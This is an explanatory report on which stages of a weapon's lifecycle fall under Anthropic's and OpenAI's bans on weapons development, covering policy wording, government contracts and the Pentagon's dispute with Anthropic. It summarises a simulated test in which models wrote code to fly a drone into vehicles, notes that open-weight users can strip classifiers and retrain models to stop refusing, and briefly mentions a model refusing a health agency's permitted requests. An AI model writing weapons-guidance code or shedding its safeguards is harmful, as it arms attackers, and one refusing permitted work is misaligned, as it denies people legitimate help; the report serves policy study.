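# Which stages of a weapon's lifecycle count as weapons development under AI usage restrictions

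## What are the stages of a weapon's life, and what restricts AI work on them?

A weapon's lifecycle runs from stating a need through design, testing, manufacture, service and upkeep to disposal. Companies that build large AI models publish usage policies that commonly forbid using the models for weapons development. That term clearly covers designing a new warhead, but readers could disagree about whether it also covers drafting the purchase contract, replacing a worn fin or running a simulated battle with the finished weapon.

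How "weapons development" is interpreted affects a great deal of work. According to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of Congress, the US Department of Defense expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on developing and acquiring its most expensive weapons, and its major programmes now take over twelve years on average to deliver a capability. Weapons can then stay in service for decades. The same review covers programmes to fit new engines and a new radar to the B-52, a bomber that first flew in 1952.

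### From need to disposal

The American scheme for dividing a weapon's life into stages is a convenient reference because it is public and detailed. The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the instruction that governs large programmes, sets out five phases with formal decisions between them. The main decisions are Milestones A, B and C. According to the Congressional Research Service, a programme must meet specific requirements in statute and regulation at each milestone before it can continue. The department has been overhauling this system since November 2025, and in January 2026 it replaced its process for setting requirements, but the phases have so far stayed the same. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the department's buyers, shows no change to the instruction after November 2021, and DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition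 (MCA)* still used the same phase names in June 2026.

Work on a weapon starts with materiel solution analysis ("materiel" is military equipment). Officials take a documented gap in what the forces can do, compare ways of filling it, estimate the lifetime cost of each, and begin to write requirements for a particular system. Nearly all of this is reading, arithmetic and writing, and a language model can help with each by summarising threat studies, tabulating the options or drafting a requirement. It can also help with the acquisition paperwork in every later phase, meaning the requirements, solicitations, contracts and evaluations a government uses to buy weapons.

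Milestone A begins the technology maturation and risk reduction phase. Several firms usually compete to show that the uncertain parts of the design, such as a new sensor or motor, work in relevant conditions, and they build prototypes and a preliminary design. A model might write simulations, search the technical literature or compare prototype results during this phase. The department also settles the requirements in this phase, so requirements writing and engineering happen at the same time.

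At Milestone B the department commits money to engineering and manufacturing development. Contractors complete the detailed design of hardware and software, build the system and test it against the requirements. The phase ends when the design is stable and the manufacturing process is under control. It also produces the support package for later maintenance and the training devices, which designers develop in parallel with the weapon so that the devices replicate it properly.

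Coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct programs over many steps, are probably most useful in this phase. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave several models a simulated quadcopter drone and asked them to write software to steer it into a vehicle. Each trial allowed twelve launches. After each launch, the model received the miss distance, flight path, sensor log and camera footage, as a human engineer would after a flight test, and could rewrite its code. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches and one moving at road speed on 47%. Across all nine settings, some with camouflage, decoys or evasive driving, it hit on 20% of 540 launches. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit on 1.6%.

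These tests took place only in simulation, and a language model cannot machine an airframe, so the figures measure software skill, not the ability to produce a working weapon. But that skill has been scarce and expensive, and people are already looking for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* counts three weapons cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, involving software for firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs.

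Milestone C moves a programme into production and deployment. The factory first builds at a low rate, testers test the first units under operational conditions, and the department then decides whether to start full-rate production. A model could schedule the line, write programs for machine tools or search inspection records for the cause of a recurring defect.

Operations and support begins when the first systems reach their users, so it overlaps with production. Most of it is sustainment, which keeps existing weapons working through maintenance, repair, spare parts, technical manuals and life extension. The stage ends with disposal, when the owner demilitarises the weapon, making it useless for its military purpose, and gets rid of it safely. The work is again mostly text and logistics. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, includes supply-chain optimisation, logistics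 planning and access to information about weapon systems in its list of military uses for generative AI. A model could also diagnose a fault from a log, or draft the safety paperwork for scrapping old explosives.

### What can stand in the way

A request for help at any of these stages can run into several restrictions at once, and different people write and enforce them.

The most visible restriction is Anthropic's public *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's models, including customers who reach them through a cloud provider. One section covers weapons. The policy restricts uses rather than whole industries, so an arms manufacturer may hold an account and use it for payroll. Anthropic monitors for violations and can warn a user or slow, suspend or close the account. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the current text, in effect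 since 12 November 2026, draws on misuse the company had observed in weapons development and other fields.

Contracts can change those terms for a particular customer. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain governmental customers if it judges that the contract and the safeguards around it are adequate to contain the harm. A contract can therefore exempt a stage of weapons work. A policy can also exempt a stage expressly, or in practice by not mentioning it. An exemption by omission is the weakest of the three because the company can reinterpret the omission at any time.

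Developers of open-weight models have little means of enforcing restrictions on use. They publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer never sees the requests and has no account to close, so even a strict licence is hard to enforce. Some licences forbid particular uses, while others, such as the MIT licence common in open-source software, place no limit on purpose.

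Developers also build restrictions into the product. They train models to refuse some requests, and they add classifiers, which are programs that flag or block forbidden requests or outputs. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had added new classifiers against surveillance and conventional weapons development. Such filters only approximate the written policy. Anthropic warns users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and it runs programmes that let vetted users in cyber security and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. Users of an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

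The law applies to both companies and users, whatever usage policies say. Treaties ban some classes of weapon outright, and export controls can require a government licence before anyone provides technical help on a weapon across a border. But most states allow authorised firms to make conventional arms, so a task can be lawful and still breach a usage policy. A classifier may also block a task that a naval officer has permission to do under a tailored contract that their ministry negotiated. Someone using an open-weight model at home may commit a crime without meeting any obstacle.

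### Dual use

All of these restrictions have to deal with dual use, meaning that many goods, programs and kinds of knowledge have both civilian and military applications. In the drone tests, the simulated quadcopter ran Betaflight, free flight-control software popular with hobbyists, and the models used OpenCV, a general image-processing library. A film crew could use code that keeps a moving car in the middle of a camera frame. The exercise was weapons work because the instruction was to fly into the car.

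A rule-maker can restrict work on the parts of a system that have weapons functionality, meaning those that aim, fire, guide or deliver force, as opposed to the engine, the radio or the seats. Alternatively, the rule-maker can restrict any work whose purpose is to contribute to a weapon. The radio in a missile launcher would be restricted under the purpose test but not the parts test, because it has no weapons functionality but has no purpose apart from the weapon. The parts test is easier to apply, because a reviewer can usually tell from a request for code what the code does, but often can't tell who will use it. However, the parts test also allows work without which the weapon would be useless.

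Some stages of the lifecycle are also more dual-use than others. A program that schedules production in a missile factory would work in a washing-machine factory with the part names changed, and a good template for a maintenance manual suits any machine. Software that computes where a warhead should burst has far fewer civilian uses.

### Two senses of "development"

In the narrow sense, development is the work done before a weapon enters serial production, such as research, design, and building and testing prototypes. The American phases give this sense some support, since the one called "engineering and manufacturing development" ends at Milestone C, a formal decision with a date. In the broad sense, development is any work that creates a weapon or makes it more capable, at whatever stage, including manufacture and improvements to fielded weapons (those already in service with armed forces).

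The Department of Defense's practice also supports the broad sense. Its policy calls for "continuous adaptation, and frequent modular upgrades", and it wants programmes to use open designs that can accept new subsystems later. DAU describes the whole sequence of phases as a way to "acquire and modernize" military systems. Milestone C also doesn't always clearly separate development from production. A ship or spacecraft costs too much to build a prototype only for testing, so the department tests the first one off the line and then puts it into service, and it may merge Milestones B and C to do so. Software-intensive components can follow a separate pathway of repeated releases.

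GAO has pressed the department to go further and adopt iterative development, in which a programme first delivers a minimum viable product (an initial set of capabilities) and then builds on it. Its auditors still find that most programmes do not fully work this way, and they describe the status quo as slow and linear. The narrow sense therefore still fairly describes how most large American weapons come about, though it poorly describes how the department says it wants to work and will become less accurate if the reforms succeed.

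Both senses of "development" create problems for anyone drafting a rule for AI models. A ban on development in the narrow sense stops applying at Milestone C and doesn't cover production, even though a design harms nobody until someone builds it. The broad sense covers production but has no clear limit. A missile with a fresh battery is more capable than one with a dead battery, but few people would say that the technician who replaced the battery had developed a weapon. To be usable, the broad sense must distinguish upgrades, which change what an existing weapon can do, from work that restores what it could do before.

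### One missile and nine tasks

These distinctions are easier to keep apart with an invented example, a truck-launched guided missile that carries a small warhead up to 40 kilometres and finds armoured vehicles with a camera in its nose. A lawful manufacturer builds it for its own country's army. Over the missile's life, people bring nine tasks to an AI model. The weapon, maker and customer are the same for every task, so if a rule treats two tasks differently, the difference must be due to the stage or the nature of the work.

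The phase in which a task takes place does not alone show what kind of work it is. Contractors prepare the first maintenance instructions during engineering and manufacturing development, years before mechanics use them. The army may include the missile in a wargame before anyone has designed it, to find out whether it would be worth buying. In a wargame, human or AI players make decisions in a simulated conflict and see the consequences.

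| Task | When it usually comes up | What the model would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Write the range requirement | Materiel solution analysis, with revisions in the next phase | A statement that the missile must reach 40 kilometres, with the reasons |
| Write guidance code | Technology maturation; engineering and manufacturing development | Software that steers the missile to the vehicle its camera has found |
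| Analyse flight-test data | Engineering and manufacturing development; operational testing | An explanation of why a test shot fell 15 metres short |
| Schedule the assembly line | Production and deployment | A plan of which station does what, and when |
| Rewrite the repair manual | Operations and support | Clearer instructions for finding and replacing faulty parts |
| Extend the range | After the missile has entered service | Design changes that take it from 40 to 60 kilometres |
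| Patch the software in service | Operations and support | New code after units in the field report a fault |
| Build an operator trainer | Engineering and manufacturing development onwards | A simulation in which crews learn to load, aim and fire |
| Run a wargame that features the missile | Any time, including before the missile exists | A simulated campaign in which players decide where to place the launchers and when to fire |

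## Which stages do AI companies' public usage policies name?

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid weapons work in their public usage policies, but they word the ban differently. Anthropic lists things a user may not do to or with a weapon, and it has rewritten the list several times. OpenAI names three activities in a single line. Neither company organises its rule around the weapon lifecycle, so anyone asking about a particular stage has to find the nearest word in the policy and decide whether it covers that stage.

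### Anthropic's list from 2023 to 2026

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five texts in Anthropic's version history, two of which took effect in June 2024. Their main verbs changed as follows.

| In force from | What users may not do with weapons in general |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | "Design, market, help distribute or utilize" them |
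| 6 June 2024 | "Produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" them |
| 15 September 2025 | "Produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire" them |
| 12 November 2026 | "Develop, produce, modify, design, or test" them; develop or operate certain weapons software and components; arm drones and vehicles; illegally acquire, sell or transfer weapons |

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed weapons under a heading about illegal or highly regulated goods and services, alongside human trafficking and sports betting. The weapons ban did not mention manufacturing. But the policy's opening words barred any use "in connection with" the listed activities, and one of these was to "utilize" weapons. Rewriting the repair manual for a missile in service is plausibly connected with using the missile, so this policy, the oldest and shortest, may have been the most likely to cover maintenance.

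In June 2024 Anthropic added "produce" and "modify", which extended the policy to manufacture and upgrades, and removed "utilize" and the phrase "in connection with". The same version has a clause, absent in 2023, that lets the company agree to different terms with some governments. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which announced the new text, mentions neither the wording changes nor the government clause, so it doesn't show whether they were related. It covers elections, privacy, younger users and high-risk advice.

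The September 2025 version removed "market" and "distribute" and added "illegally acquire". The 2024 list covered an advertising brochure for a lawful arms manufacturer, but no verb in the 2025 list does. At the purchasing stage, an army that buys missiles under its own country's law does not "illegally acquire" them. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, a page from a service that tracks changes to company terms, quotes the clause in full. The 2025 version also banned developing "weaponization and delivery processes", evading the controls on buying weapons, and making high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. ConductAtlas describes the purpose of these bans as preventing mass-casualty weapons, which is too narrow, since the first item applied to rifles as well as nerve gas. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) summarised "some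 of the changes" in that version and left out the ones on weapons.

The current text is much longer and has its own heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons". Its general list of verbs now includes "develop" and "test". Testing had been the most obvious omission. Someone who asked Claude why a trial shot fell 15 metres short was not clearly producing, modifying or designing anything, although they would normally use the answer to modify the weapon. "Develop" adds less because it overlaps with "design" and "produce", but its inclusion makes it harder to argue that a rough prototype is not yet a design.

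Anthropic also changed what the verbs apply to. Besides weapons and explosives, they now cover the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems". The policy does not define that phrase, but it suggests that only the parts that make a system work as a weapon count, which would exclude the engine of a missile launcher's truck. The verbs also cover other systems, "including retrofitted hardware", designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force". Earlier versions covered systems designed to harm or kill people, so a device built to destroy an unmanned radar station fits the new wording better.

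A separate item covers software and components for testing or operating weapons, such as those for targeting, fire control and engagement. Anthropic removed "utilize" in 2024, and this item's "develop or operate" restores part of what that word covered. Users may not have Claude write fire-control code or run it. The item is also the clearest case of a rule that does not depend on the stage, because guidance code is software for operating a weapon whether the missile is a first prototype or has been in service for ten years.

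Another item forbids users to "weaponize or integrate weapons onto drones, vehicles" and other unmanned or autonomous platforms. This new wording explicitly covers combining a commercial drone with an existing grenade. The earlier reference to "weaponization" could cover that too, but a user might have argued that it didn't apply because they had designed neither the drone nor the grenade.

The policy lists more verbs for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than for any other kind. Users may not design, synthesise, produce, acquire, operate, test or deploy them, or plan their deployment. The word "illegally" does not appear before "acquire". This item covers nearly a whole lifecycle, but it does not mention storage, maintenance or disposal. It also names "explosive or improvised explosive devices". Read literally, that phrase includes a missile with an explosive warhead,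 so the item would forbid helping any army to buy one. The word "illegally" in the rule on acquiring weapons would then have almost no effect for munitions, so the phrase more likely refers to bombs of the kind associated with terrorism, which Anthropic could make clear by adding a few words.

Anthropic explained the revision in fairly general terms, writing that most of the updates were meant to clarify existing rules and that new examples were needed because Claude had taken on "longer, more independent work" in the previous year. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge, adds that the company had found several attempts to build guidance or control software for weapons, which explains the emphasis on software.

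If Anthropic's remark about clarifying existing rules applies to the weapons section, the company believed that testing and guidance software were already forbidden when the older lists mentioned neither. This inference isn't certain, because Anthropic described only "most" of the updates that way. Still, a policy may forbid an activity that it doesn't name.

### OpenAI's three activities

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples of prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm. Biddle (2024) reported in The Intercept article *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* that the company had removed the military example without announcing it. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and listed "develop or use weapons" as an example.

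Before OpenAI removed its ban on military use, the stage of a weapon's life hardly mattered under its rules. An army could not use the models to design a missile and, on a plain reading, could not use them to repair one, train its crews or run a wargame, because these are all military activities. Once the ban was gone, an army needed to know which of its tasks counted as developing or using weapons. OpenAI also widened its weapons rule at the same time, from developing weapons to developing or using them.

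OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer and more readable. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told Biddle that a principle such as not harming others was "broad yet easily grasped", but would not say whether it ruled out all military use. *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes a later statement to the news site Engadget, in which the company said that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the ban on "military" uses had allowed this work. This ambiguity is a real defect in a ban on a whole sector, although OpenAI could also have fixed it by adding an exception for defensive cyber security.

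Two specialists whom Biddle consulted thought the new text left much open. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, saw a shift from a clear prohibition towards "flexibility and compliance with the law", and pointed out that much weapons development is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, could imagine OpenAI supporting "operational infrastructures" as long as the work was not weapons development "narrowly defined". She thought it would be disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while denying involvement in weapons, because a weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control. This was a point about responsibility, however, and she thought the rule itself probably did not forbid such work.

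By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use" for conventional weapons and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, use the same wording. The changelog describes the 2025 revision as a move to one set of policies for all products. It gives no reason for adding "procurement" and does not define any of the three terms.

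OpenAI's term "procurement" is broader than anything Anthropic has written about buying conventional weapons. OpenAI's policy does not limit the term to illegal procurement, and it has a separate line for "illicit activities, goods, or services", so the term presumably covers some lawful purchases too. It is less clear whether it covers every document in a defence ministry's purchasing office.

"Development" in OpenAI's policy is best read in its broad sense, which covers manufacture and upgrades. In the narrow sense, development ends when serial production begins. Procurement is what the buyer does, and use comes after delivery, so a strict reading of the three terms would not cover a factory that schedules its missile assembly line with an OpenAI model. It seems very unlikely that OpenAI intends to forbid designing and buying a missile but permit making it.

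"Use" is the word most likely to cover maintenance. An army maintains missiles so that it can fire them, and a user whose purpose is to keep them ready to fire is arguably working "for" their use. But in ordinary speech, a mechanic who replaces a missile's battery has serviced the missile, not used it. OpenAI's sentence allows both interpretations. It forbids using the services "for" the three activities, which emphasizes the purpose of a request, whereas Anthropic's verbs emphasize what the user is doing.

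OpenAI also bars users from using its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval", which makes some of these distinctions less important. A navy, unlike a publisher of hobby wargames, needs approval to run a wargame even if no weapon in it counts as developed, procured or used. OpenAI can also grant case-by-case exceptions to its restrictions, which apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions.

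### The stages side by side

In the table below, "named" means that a word in the policy, in its ordinary sense, describes the stage. "Arguably covered" means that a reasonable reader could interpret a word in the policy to include the stage, and "silent" means that such an interpretation would be strained. These labels are interpretations of the current public texts, which the companies may apply differently.

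| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Arguably covered: a requirement begins to settle the design | Arguably covered by "development" |
| Purchase | Silent on lawful purchases of conventional weapons; illegal acquisition named | Named: "procurement" |
| Design and prototypes | Named | Named: "development" |
| Testing | Named, including software and components for tests | Arguably covered: testing is normally part of development |
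| Manufacture | Named: "produce" | Arguably covered, if "development" has its broad sense |
| Maintenance and repair | Silent, unless the work involves software or components for operating the weapon | Arguably covered by "use" |
| Upgrades | Named: "modify" | Arguably covered, if "development" has its broad sense |
| Software updates in service | Named for targeting, fire control and similar functions; silent on an inventory program | Arguably covered by "development" or "use" |
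| Operator training | Arguably covered: a trainer teaches crews to operate the weapon | Arguably covered by "use" |
| Wargames | Silent | Silent on weapons grounds; national security users need approval |
| Use in combat | Named for targeting, fire control and engagement software | Named: "use" |
| Disposal | Silent, though "modify" fits literally | Silent |

The verbs in a rule have to be read in light of its purpose, as disposal shows. Demilitarising a missile modifies it, and "modify" is on Anthropic's list, but the change makes the missile harmless, and a rule against developing weapons can't have been meant to obstruct their destruction. The same principle applies to the stages in the middle of the table.

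Rules other than the weapons rule can also apply. Anthropic has barred "battlefield management" since 2023, and its current policy lists it among the forbidden ways of targeting or tracking people without their consent. Software that helps a commander track enemy soldiers could breach that rule even if it had no connection to a weapon, but a wargame with invented soldiers would not, because it tracks no real people.

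### How to read an omission

Anthropic introduces its weapons list with "This includes", so the items are examples, and a stage is not permitted just because the list omits it. To count, an unlisted activity should at least resemble one of the examples or what the heading describes, which is developing or designing weapons. Helping to extend a missile's range by a method the list doesn't mention would easily qualify, but ordering tyres for the truck that carries the missile would not.

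However, the heading doesn't fully settle which stages the section covers. Anthropic's list includes operating fire-control software and selling weapons illegally, and neither is development or design in any normal sense. Anthropic evidently wanted the section to cover more than its title suggests, which weakens the argument that maintenance falls outside the section simply because it isn't development.

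Comparing the weapons section with the rest of Anthropic's policy gives better evidence, but the evidence is mixed. The section on deceptive campaigns forbids users to "build, improve, maintain, or contribute to" the tools and infrastructure of such campaigns, while the weapons section does not use the word "maintain". Lawyers often infer from such a contrast that the omission was deliberate. But other sections also contain explicit exemptions. The section on computer security ends by stating that it does not prohibit authorised security research, and the section on surveillance has a similar list of permitted work. The weapons section has no exemptions for maintenance, training, wargames or anything else. If Anthropic had decided that some stages were acceptable for everyone, it could have listed them in the same way.

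A new paragraph in the 2026 text lets an arms manufacturer hold an account, because it says that the policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". The use must still comply with the rest of the policy, so whether a particular task is allowed depends on the list.

In OpenAI's line on weapons, the word "including" introduces kinds of weapon, not kinds of activity, so grammatically the list of three activities is complete and the rule doesn't cover a stage outside all three. In practice, the three words can be read broadly enough that few stages are safely outside them. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", so even a correct reading of the weapons line does not guarantee service.

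Relying on an omission in Anthropic's usage policy is now riskier for its customers. Rijo points out that the company used to act when it learned of a violation, but under the new text it may act when it suspects one. A maintenance contractor who relies on the policy not naming maintenance may be right and still lose access while Anthropic decides.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the power to interpret the prohibitions they publish, so a stage that their policies don't mention may or may not be prohibited. The MIT licence, by contrast, sets no limit on purpose, so it permits use at any stage without having to name it.

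### Is sustainment exempt?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's current public usage policy has an express exemption for maintenance, repair, spare parts or technical manuals, and Anthropic's texts of 2023 and June 2024 have none either. People sometimes claim that AI companies forbid weapons development but exempt sustainment, which is wrong about these policies if "exempt" means that the text grants permission.

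Anthropic's policy bans weapons work for all users and all uses, and repeats the ban in its section on machinery as a reminder. The policy also imposes extra safety requirements when Claude controls machinery that could hurt someone. It excludes "monitoring, sensing, or reporting on equipment without controlling it" from those requirements, along with code and machine-tool instructions that a qualified person reviews before use. Diagnosing a fault in a launcher from its sensor log, or programming a lathe to make a spare fin, may seem to fit these exclusions, but they lift only the extra requirements and do not exempt either task from the weapons ban.

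A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Anthropic's list has no verb for restoring a weapon to its previous condition, so ordinary repair is exempt by omission, at least where it doesn't involve targeting or fire-control software or components. The policy uses "maintain" elsewhere, which supports this reading. The text probably allows a request to make the instructions for replacing a worn fin easier to follow. It doesn't allow a request to design a better fin, because that modifies the weapon, and a request to manufacture replacement fins is doubtful, because that produces part of a weapon. Under OpenAI's policy, even the first request is uncertain, because it depends on the meaning of "use".

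The belief that sustainment is exempt may come partly from what the companies have said about governments. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic (2026) said it supported all lawful national security uses of AI except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. That position would allow a lot of maintenance and weapons development. But it describes what Anthropic was willing to agree to with a government customer, and a private repair contractor with an ordinary account can rely only on the public usage policy.

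## What changes when the customer is a government?

A government's contract can permit uses that the public usage policy forbids. For example, an older Anthropic help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, said the company might let "carefully selected government entities" use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept every other restriction in force, including the ban on "the design or use of weapons". The exception applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower tiers in Anthropic's scheme for managing catastrophic risks. A defence ministry granted this exception could have asked Claude to analyse reports about a foreign missile, but not to help design its own.

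The page also listed what Anthropic considered before making an exception: whether the model suited the work, what the law authorised the agency to do, whether the agency would keep talking to the company, what safeguards existed against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency was under. Most of these criteria concern the customer, and an agency trusted to build a missile could presumably be trusted to repair one. If Anthropic relaxed its weapons ban on such grounds, it would have little reason to stop at a particular stage of the lifecycle.

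The usage policy's own clause on governments lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", and it doesn't list any bans that must stay in place. Buying, maintaining and firing weapons are all part of an army's mission, so a contract under this clause could permit work at every stage. It could also permit work at just one, such as by letting a naval repair yard diagnose faults but not redesign parts. None of the contract terms made public so far divides weapons work by stage.

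The clause covers government customers, but private firms design and build most weapons. To exempt a missile manufacturer, the AI company would have to give that firm the same terms as the army.

### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out tasks over many steps. The office mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems in its announcement, but no stage of a weapon's lifecycle.

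More detail emerged in September 2026, after a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". These are prototypes of AI tools, so the word "prototype" is not evidence that anyone agreed to work on a prototype weapon. Their intended uses included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence.

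Some of this work overlaps with the weapon lifecycle. Logistics includes supplying spare parts, but also food and fuel. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to hold tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, which are simulated scenarios similar to wargames. The contracts also included plans to refine the companies' models for problems in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The Intercept reported nothing about writing weapon requirements, manufacturing weapons or repairing them. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions.

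Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies had professed red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The quoted contract language supports only the weaker claim that the companies agreed to refine models for problems in that area, which could mean work on unarmed cargo drones or on missiles. But the phrase has no visible exception for weapons, so the companies' public weapons bans may not have applied to this work unchanged.

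The best public evidence of Anthropic's limits on government use comes from its later lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The order does not reproduce the policy or mention whether it still banned weapons design.

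At least the ban on using weapons had probably weakened. In a memorandum quoted in the order, a senior Pentagon official described the use of Claude in "our warfighting systems" as clearly permitted under the existing terms. The Intercept also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" during the bombing of Iran, although the public policy now bars targeting software. Both accounts concern combat, so they don't show whether a Pentagon engineer could have used Claude to help design a better warhead.

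A contract also has to match the product the customer receives. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and that the usage policy for this work was "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was instead using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. An army could have permission to rewrite a missile's repair manual and still be refused if it used the wrong version of the model.

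### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing making Claude available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". That wording would have lifted the restrictions for the missile's manufacturer as well as the army. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

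On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

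Amodei refused the day before the deadline. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each restriction. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and argued that some of it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He did not object in principle to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, and thought they might be critical to national defence, but he judged current models too unreliable to power them.

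On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law could restrict contractors' use of Claude only on the department's own contracts. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

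The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict the armed forces more than the law does. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, warning of operational uncertainty when the supplier of a mission-critical model reserves control over lawful military uses.

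This is a serious objection to restricting combat use, since a missile crew may have only seconds to act, but a weaker one to restricting design, since engineers can usually wait a few days for an answer about a new missile fin. Anthropic said that operational decisions were the military's role, that it wanted no part in them, and that its only concerns were its two exceptions. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

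Two courts have since reached different results, because the Pentagon had acted under two statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the designation Hegseth had made under a 2010 procurement law. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. It also noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close here". The court accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

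The other case concerned a procurement security act of 2018 and went to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, then upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for regarding the continued integration of Claude as a national security risk.

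On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

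The exclusion under the 2018 act stands for now. The department has also been replacing Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported the plan in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon may therefore forbid a contractor from using Claude to analyse missile test data for it, even if Anthropic would allow it.

### OpenAI's terms and the May 2026 agreements

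OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks as Anthropic's deadline expired, and published part of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules.

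On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

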